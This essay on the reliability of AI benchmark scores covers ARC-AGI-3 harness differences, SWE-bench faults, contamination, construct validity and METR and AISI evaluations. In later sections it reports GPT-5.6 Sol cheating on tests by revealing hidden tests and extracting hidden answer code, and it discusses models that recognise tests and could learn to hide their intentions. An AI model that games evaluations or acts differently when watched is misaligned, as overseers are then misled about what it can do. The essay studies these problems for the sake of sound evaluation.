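If each premise is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The announcement could still be true if one of them were false, but the score would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

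The score is the easiest premise to check, although it can change with the harness and may not show what the system did. For example, the launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says that the benchmark squares a system's efficiency, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level earns only 25% for it. If we ignore the cap on each level and the extra weight for later ones, Astra could have scored 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline in 63% of the games and scoring nothing in the others. These are very different weaknesses. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, so the second explanation is probably closer to the truth.

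### Are the tasks sound?

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for a benchmark it had created. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of an older benchmark, SWE-bench, whose problems are bugs that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. Its solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests that check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. Some of SWE-bench's tests rejected correct solutions, so in 2024 OpenAI had experienced engineers screen 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500.

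Many faults survived the screening. OpenAI audited 138 problems, out of the 500, that its o3 model had failed to solve reliably in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need, and others checked for features that weren't in the bug report.

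The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems audited, not of the whole benchmark. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500, and the audit didn't cover the other 362. We should expect a lower rate of this kind of fault among those, because a faulty test makes models fail and the audit looked only at problems that a model often failed. For the same reason, the audit was unlikely to find tests that pass incorrect work.

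Tests that reject correct work make a model look less capable than it is. A flawless programmer who failed all 82 problems with such tests would score 83.6%. A model that scores much higher has either guessed the details the tests require or seen them in training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks drawn from public and private code. On its 731 public tasks, frontier models' pass rate rose from 23.3% (about 170 tasks) to 80.3% (587 tasks) in eight months. Neither figure measures how well models do on the private code. OpenAI has since audited this benchmark too, using a pipeline that searches models' attempts and the records of their failures for signs of faulty tasks.

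Even mathematics benchmarks whose problems have definite answers can contain many errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a revision of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, that addressed errors in 42% of them, counting all difficulty levels together. The hardest level, Tier 4, had 50 problems at its launch in 2025 and has 43 in the revised version, so scores from before and after the revision are not directly comparable.

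### Has the model seen the answers?

Researchers speak of contamination when test material gets into a model's training data. If a model remembers the answers to a share *e* of the tasks and solves new tasks at a rate *p*, then

score = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *p*

A model that solves 60% of new tasks but has memorized the answers to 20% of the test would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. Anyone who knew the memorized share could work back to the 60%, but outsiders rarely know what a model trained on. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to memorization because its bugs and their fixes were public before the benchmark existed. OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had trained on some of the problems.

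Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower process in which many researchers compete on one benchmark and keep whichever methods raise the score, so that over the years those methods come to suit that particular test. This can happen without a model seeing any answers. When other researchers gave models new questions of the same kind as those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the models did significantly worse. Bean and colleagues consider contamination the likely reason. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites experiments in which just changing the names in arithmetic problems could shift performance drastically.

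The usual defence is a held-out set of tasks that the benchmark's owner doesn't publish. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use for their own evaluations and 55 private ones for competitions. Astra's scores come from the semi-private games. Some trust in the developer is still necessary, because a commercial model usually runs on its developer's computers, which receive the games during the test.

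Secrecy also makes results harder for outsiders to check. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that write programs to model unfamiliar games, reports results only on the 25 public games, because ARC Prize does not release the others for general academic use. Keeping games hidden also doesn't stop a developer from practising on the public ones and learning what kind of puzzle to expect. If that practice helps, a high score on the hidden games shows that a model can learn this kind of game, which is less than ARC Prize wants to measure.

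### What does the test measure?

There is no standard sample of intelligence to check a test against, the way we can check one tape measure against another. Psychologists have long had the same problem with personality and mental ability. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging such tests by whether their results fit the predictions of a theory. For example, a theory of anxiety might predict that people will score higher on an anxiety test just before an operation than a month after it. If they do, the result supports both the theory and the test. If they don't, at least one of the two is wrong, and finding out which takes more research.

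In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two kinds of evidence for construct validity. Convergent evidence shows that tests of the same construct agree with each other. Discriminant evidence shows that they agree with each other more than with tests of different constructs. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model that does well on one should also do well on the other. But if MATH scores predict knowledge of geography or history trivia as well as they predict FrontierMath scores, the two benchmarks may be measuring something more general, such as skill at taking tests.

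Authors of benchmarks often present no evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed one. A team of 29 experts then recorded how each paper defined, sampled and scored what it set out to measure:

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
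| Defined what it meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Presented some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of a similar kind | 35.2% |
| Compared models' scores with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used random sampling for at least some tasks | 17.1% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested. Reusing existing tests is common and can also introduce unintended bias. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score therefore doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, on which language models make more mistakes.

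A benchmark can be good even if its authors never wrote down why, so the survey doesn't show that the other 46.6% are invalid. The survey's categories also required judgement, and two reviewers who independently assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The survey stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

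In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They excluded four benchmarks because the best models scored much like the average one, and another four because of formatting problems. They then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks mostly agreed with one another, which is convergent evidence that they measure the same thing. But they agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks, so there was no discriminant evidence that they measure reasoning separately from knowledge. In these rankings, only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities.

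The same pattern appeared in the answers to individual questions. Desai and colleagues tried to predict which questions a model would get right, first assuming that it had one underlying ability for a pair of benchmarks, then assuming a separate ability for each. They scored these predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Assuming separate abilities improved the score by 0.011 when they paired a reasoning benchmark with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 when they paired two reasoning benchmarks. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating one reasoning test from another.

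How a benchmark is scored sometimes mattered more than its subject. Desai and colleagues distinguished three formats: multiple-choice questions, free answers that must match a key exactly, and free answers that another language model grades. In an analysis of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared format had about twice as much effect on agreement between benchmarks as a shared subject did (0.275 against 0.138).

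BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, shows how a test can fail to measure what it is meant to. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more as reasoning benchmarks do than as other bias benchmarks do. A new model that scores higher on BBQ may therefore be better at reasoning but no less prejudiced.

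### One ability or several?

The missing discriminant evidence doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model. Newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so tests of quite different abilities can rank them in the same order. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged five to twelve because both increase with age, and the correlation largely disappears among children of the same age.

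Kearns tried to allow for this using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

To look for the abilities behind the scores, Kearns used factor analysis, a method from psychology. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, or factors, plus an error:

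score = *L*₁*f*₁ + *L*₂*f*₂ + … + error

Here the *f*s are the model's abilities and the *L*s measure how much the task draws on each. The standard version of the method produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks and rose with model size. Kearns argued that this factor was mostly a stand-in for size, though earlier researchers had called such a factor a general ability. In a new version that allowed size to influence the abilities, no factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

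This is weaker evidence against a general ability than it seems. The new version also assumed that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. That change alone, without information about size, split the dominant factor in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The new version also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a smaller average error than a rival method, 1.16 against 1.47, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.64).

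Some newer benchmarks, such as GDPval, imitate paid professional work. If they measure something that academic tests don't, a high score on them is better evidence that AI can do such work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined whether they do, using 96 model configurations with scores on 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the strongest factor.

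Zhu then tested validity in two ways, with conflicting results. In the structural test, Zhu removed the effect of release date and looked for a separate economic factor, but found none, because only one factor was stronger than random numbers would produce. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the economic benchmarks, a simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%, so the average missed some information.

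That information wasn't specifically economic, since using several factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks. The advantage reversed when Zhu used decision trees, a different kind of statistical model, though these fitted the economic scores less well. A high GDPval score is therefore good evidence that a model does well on tests in general, but the study gives little reason to treat the score as a separate measure of the ability to do paid work. Neither analysis could have settled this, because both compare benchmarks only with other benchmarks.

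### Does the ability carry over?

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Its post on Astra repeated the warning and explained why. The games are narrow in scope and format, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. Much real work is different. A hospital manager trying to reduce waiting times has to decide which patients' waits matter most, and a plan that works one winter may fail the next.

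ARC Prize made the statement before the result, so nobody can say it invented the objection after a machine had mastered its test. But the foundation had also made statements that sound less cautious. Before Astra's release, a page on its website said readers could "declare the arrival of AGI" when a system matched the learning efficiency of humans. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* was blunter: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." When Astra later beat the human baseline, a reader could fairly have asked whether AGI had arrived.

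The statements are consistent under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system is not AGI if there is even one skill that people can learn and it cannot, provided that the failure comes from the model and not from its harness. A high score on the games still leaves open whether the system can learn skills outside them.

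If the ability does carry over, the score still has to clear the pass mark by more than chance could explain. Suppose someone has justified a pass mark of 80% for SWE-bench Pro. If we treat the 731 public tasks as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of a score of 80.3% is

√(0.803 × 0.197 / 731) ≈ 0.015

The model's success rate on tasks of that kind could then plausibly be anywhere from 77.4% to 83.2%, so the result doesn't show that the rate is above 80%. Only 16.0% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

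### The case for benchmark scores

Benchmarks are often better than the main alternative, which is to ask a model a few questions and form an impression. Kearns notes that this is neither scalable nor very scientific. Most benchmarks are public, so others can repeat the test, and people can use them to compare thousands of models on the same tasks. They can also take little computing time. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of processor time for their whole study, or roughly six weeks on a single processor.

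Scores are particularly useful for testing claims that AI cannot do something. ARC Prize had expected that AI would continue to need many more actions than people to work out an unfamiliar game, even when it eventually succeeded. Astra's results refuted that for the games in ARC-AGI-3. The refutation requires only that the games are sound, that Astra had not seen them and that the human baseline was fair, so it holds even if the games don't measure general intelligence or resemble anyone's job.

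Agreement across many benchmarks also carries information, since their separate faults partly cancel out. If the error on each of *k* benchmarks has a typical size σ, and the errors correlate with one another at *r*, then the typical error of their average is

σ × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*)

If 16 benchmarks each have an error of 10 points and the errors are uncorrelated, their average is off by about 2.5 points. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the average is off by about 7.3 points, and adding benchmarks cannot bring that below 7.1. Averaging doesn't remove the error the benchmarks share, just as it didn't remove the error from OPERA's loose cable. Contamination could cause a shared error, and so could a scoring format that suits some models, as Desai and colleagues' results suggest. Sixteen benchmarks in several formats, with some newly written tasks, would therefore be better evidence than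 sixteen similar ones.

Zhu found that models' average scores on eleven benchmarks predicted much of how they would do on a twelfth, economic one. Given this agreement, someone choosing between two models for a new task without direct evidence of how they perform on it would be sensible to start with the one that has the better average.

### What a score supports by itself

How much more than the score a developer needs depends on the claim. For the model that passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, the possible claims run from a plain report to a threshold:

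| Claim | What it needs besides the score |
|---|---|
| The model passed 587 of 731 tasks | Nothing |
| It did better on these tasks than an earlier model | The same test conditions, and a gap too large for chance |
| AI can fix a kind of bug that people thought was beyond it | Sound tasks of that kind that the model had not seen |
| The model can fix most bugs of this kind | Sound, unseen tasks that are representative of such bugs |
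| The model is good at software engineering | All of that, and evidence of construct validity |
| The model can do a professional engineer's job | All of that, evidence that the skill carries over, and a justified pass mark |

A developer who wants to make one of the stronger claims can publish evidence alongside the score, such as an independent audit of a random sample of the tasks and the model's results on newly written tasks. The most useful addition would be a record of how well earlier models with similar scores performed when companies used them.

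## Repeatable evaluations

GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 comes from a single run. Language models generate text partly at random, so a second run would probably give a slightly different score. A run with different software around the model gave a very different one. Before people argue about what a score supports, they need to know how much it would change if someone repeated the test.

Suppose a team reports that a model solved 80% of 200 tax problems. The result is repeatable if the same team gets about 80% again under the same conditions, and reproducible if a different team gets about 80% using the published method. A third team could replicate the result on new tasks by writing 200 new tax problems of the same kind and testing the model on them. If the model solves only 60% of those, the first score was measured correctly but depended on something specific to the original problems.

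Repeating a test guards against a lucky run, and having another team reproduce it guards against a fault in one team's equipment, such as the loose cable that twice led the OPERA experiment to measure neutrinos travelling faster than light. But neither shows whether the model can solve problems outside the test. A threshold claim covers those problems too, so it needs replication on new tasks as well as repetition and reproduction.

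### One model, two harnesses

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. The harness sends the model a text version of the current screen, the model chooses an action, and the harness sends the next screen. Astra's two scores differ because of what the model could remember from one action to the next.

In July 2026 OpenAI said that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning, the working a model writes before it answers, after each action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. ARC Prize now calls its minimal interface the Standard harness and says it lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep.

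The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation grows too long, the system summarises it, which developers call compaction, instead of cutting off the beginning.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts:

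| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: approximate cost | Provider Adapter: approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

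With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in this harness scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort in the other harness. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs also took less than a third of the time and used about half the tokens.

In the Standard column, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort but twice that with no reasoning. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. The difference could also be chance, since ARC Prize ran each setting once.

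We can estimate how much chance might matter. If the 55 semi-private games are a random sample of games of this kind, the standard error of the 62.7% is at most

√(0.627 × 0.373 / 55) ≈ 0.065

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 75%. The difference between the harnesses is far too large to be chance. The differences between the top three Standard scores could be, although all three runs used the same games, which makes them easier to compare.

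OpenAI had found a similar effect before Astra's release. Its researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, first with the official harness and then with reasoning retained and compaction switched on. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but it is hard to dismiss the effect as something OpenAI arranged, because ARC Prize, which had designed the criticized harness, then found an even larger gap with a different model on hidden games.

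### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize wants its benchmark to measure the intelligence of the model, not the ingenuity of the people who built software for it. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its testers knew, using a harness they had made by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. A common interface also allows comparisons between companies, because if each model runs with its own software, a gap between two scores may come from the models, the software or both.

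After Astra's launch, people wrongly compared its score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. TNW, which had printed the comparison, later gave the like-for-like scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, run them that way. A harness that deletes the reasoning therefore tests a product that hardly anyone uses. The Duke result doesn't rebut this objection, because keeping a model's reasoning is not a strategy for any particular game. A minimal interface also isn't automatically neutral, because it puts a model that has learned to rely on its private reasoning at a greater disadvantage than one that writes everything in its notes. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give people and machines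 the same procedure, but the people who set the human baseline could remember their plans from one move to the next.

The Standard harness is the better guide to which company has the better model. The Provider Adapter is the better guide to what a customer can get Astra to do, because any developer can switch on the same features. TNW objects that an assembled system scored 99.9% while OpenAI sells a model. That is a fair warning about the headline, but OpenAI's own products include the same kind of assembly.

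A different harness would give different results. When a harness let Astra write and run code, it built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such help. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level.

The claim "Astra scored 99.9%" is therefore incomplete. A full statement would be that GPT-6 Astra, at high effort and with OpenAI's memory features, scored 99.9% in one run on the semi-private games. Anyone repeating the test needs those details, plus the model version, the scoring rule, any tools and the spending limit.

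### Three runs out of ten

Some tests are too long or expensive to run many times. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

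AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved at a later point in its development. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint finished 6 of 10 attempts. The success rate seems to have doubled, but ten attempts reveal little about a rate. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of exactly *k* successes in ten is

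C(10, *k*) × *pᵏ* × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. A standard 95% interval contains every value of *p* that the result doesn't make implausible. For 3 successes, the lower end is the rate at which 3 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would.

| Checkpoint | Completed | Success rate | 95% interval |
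|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Newer | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The intervals mostly overlap. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two rates are equal, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer checkpoint would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

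The results on "The Last Ones" do not by themselves establish that the newer checkpoint is better, but it may well be. It also finished AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that network before. The average number of steps completed would be a sharper measure than whether an attempt finished, because it distinguishes an attempt that fails at step 31 from one that fails at step 4.

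Such figures shift easily, as GPT-5.5's did. According to Digital Today, AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI's later post gives 3 of 10. A reader who took these as success rates would think the model had become 50% more successful.

More attempts would narrow the intervals, but the results would still apply only to this one network and to AISI's budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The models were still making progress when they reached that limit, so they might have done better with more tokens.

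### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon is an attempt to summarise many tasks of different lengths in one number. The method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, begins with people. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses a kind of average of the times of those who succeed as each task's length. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead. A model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

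chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)*ᵇ*)

where *t* is the length of the task in human time, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* = *h*, the chance is one half. With *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 1, the model would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish much sooner. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a professional does in four hours, because the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. The people who set the times were also new to each project, so an experienced employee would probably be faster.

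The curve also hides how uneven success is. METR says that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the same tasks again therefore adds little. With *k* tasks and *n* runs of each, the standard error of the average success rate is

√(*B* / *k* + *W* / (*k* × *n*))

where *B* is the variance between tasks and *W* is the average variance between runs of one task. If the mixed third succeed half the time, *B* is about 0.167 and *W* about 0.083:

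| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 72 | 12.3 points |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 11.8 points |
| 72 | 1 | 72 | 5.9 points |

Replicating an evaluation on new tasks reduces statistical error more than rerunning the same tasks. More than a thousand extra runs of the same twelve tasks barely reduce the error, while using sixty new tasks halves it without increasing the number of runs.

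Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A model that solved all five could still have a true success rate as low as 48% on tasks of that length, using the same kind of interval as before. METR has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein has stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

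When so few tasks are hard enough, the analyst's choices affect the results more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularisation, a part of the curve-fitting that discourages extreme estimates. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. AISI has the same problem with its cyber time horizons, which depend on six tasks of eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly because models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

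METR published a larger set of tasks on 20 November, with a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but they bring back an old difficulty, because anyone who repeats the evaluation also has to repeat the judging. A computer gives the same program the same mark every time, whereas two researchers may disagree about whether a proposed test is useful.

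### Three scores from the same runs

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. On one task, Sol submitted unfinished work containing code that would reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

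METR then calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules:

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The model's behaviour is identical in all three rows. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, solves it honestly four times, fails three times and cheats three times. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40%, and assumes that the model could never have solved the task honestly on the attempts where it cheated. Counting cheating as success gives 70%, and assumes that it always could have. Leaving those attempts out gives 4 out of 7, or 57%, and assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if models cheat more on tasks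 they find hard. In the actual evaluation, leaving out the cheating also removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

METR's standard rule, set before it saw these results, gave 11.3 hours, but METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models. A rule fixed in advance stops a tester from choosing the most convenient answer but doesn't guarantee that the answer is accurate.

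### What outsiders need

A protocol should at least specify in advance how many runs the tester will make and which will count. If repeated runs of a test typically differ from their average by 2 points, a company that makes six runs and publishes the best will report a score about 2.5 points too high on average. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few points of noise, according to TNW.

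OpenAI's launch post for Astra shows how hard it can be to tell what happened. Forlini compared archived copies for Fortune and found that five metrics had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it invents facts, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score for a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, and the published post gave 99.99%. These two scores are close to ARC Prize's figures for max and high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to a different row of the table.

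Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. They also found that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra omitted even the number of questions in its hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was less suspicious, because model versions, harnesses and grading often change in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure. That would help whether or not anyone had chosen the figures selectively.

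ARC Prize has a written protocol and mostly follows it. It publishes its test software, which outsiders can run on the public games. It reports one run per setting, not an average, so nobody can pick the best of many attempts, but readers can't see how much the score varies. The policy, which already mentions Astra, limits spending to $10,000 per run, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it shows only systems below that limit. Yet each of the twelve Astra runs cost more, and together they cost about $358,500. Publishing the results is still useful to readers, but ARC Prize should explain any exceptions to its protocol.

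ARC Prize's safeguards for its hidden games are weaker than CASP's use of unpublished answers. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep any data from the hidden games, but accepts that some may leak anyway and plans a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also compares scores on public and hidden games to look for overfitting, where a system is too closely adapted to particular tasks. ARC Prize says the public games are harder, so a system that does much better on them than on the hidden games deserves a closer look.

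Item-level results record what happened on each task, and much of that detail is lost in an average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should publish the tasks, the test conditions, the model's answers and the score for each answer. To show that this is practical, its researchers built an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models. With such data, an outsider can find a faulty question, remove it and recalculate the score without running the model again.

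For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 recordings of play. The two models had scored only 0.43% and 0.18%, but the recordings showed that they failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory of a game and act on it with confidence. GPT-5.5 was more likely to think of the right theory but didn't turn it into a plan. In one game, Opus completed the first level while misunderstanding what its main action did, then got stuck on the second. A reader who saw only the first level's score would have thought Opus understood the game.

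Publishing everything conflicts with keeping tasks hidden. A tester can reduce the conflict by first releasing scores for tasks identified only by number, then releasing the tasks once a new set has replaced them. Outsiders could check the arithmetic immediately and the quality of the tasks later.

Independent testing also depends on what a developer permits. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

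METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had deeper access but is harder to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are. But they have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

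### Models that change or recognise a test

Physicists who doubt an old measurement of water's boiling point can measure it again, but researchers may be unable to repeat an AI evaluation because the model is no longer available. In January, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and wanted to recalculate its earlier time horizons, but did so for only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the harness, and some were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

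A model can also change while keeping its name. AISI reported both 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 for "Claude Mythos Preview". In 2025 critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 scores from an internal version instead of the released one. TNW reports that OpenAI revised one of Sol's scores from 5.5% to 11.5% using a level of reasoning effort that customers cannot buy. Developers could prevent much of this confusion by giving each tested version a permanent identifier and keeping that version available to independent testers for a few years, even after they stop selling it. This would cost them money. It might also be unwise if the model is dangerous, but in that case only a few approved testers would need access.

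Keeping the model fixed doesn't help if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. METR observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This doesn't prove that the awareness changed its results, but if it did, repeating the test could not correct the error. Suppose a model succeeds 70% of the time in ordinary use but 50% of the time when it recognises a test for a dangerous ability. A hundred careful tests will give a result of about 50%, and so will a second team's, as long as the model can tell that they are tests. Tests can also overstate ordinary performance, if a model follows its instructions more carefully when it detects that it is being watched.

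Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work, or read the model's private reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. METR had access to Sol's reasoning, and OpenAI says it avoids training models on whether that reasoning looks acceptable, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions. METR was partly reassured because Sol's cheating was so easy to see. It would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have become more honest or only better at avoiding detection. Either change would produce the same clean result, however often anyone repeated the test, and METR thinks telling them apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

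## What a single demonstration proves

Some of the most striking demonstrations of AI can't be repeated. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A first proof can be found only once, so nobody can rerun the test to see how often Claude would succeed.

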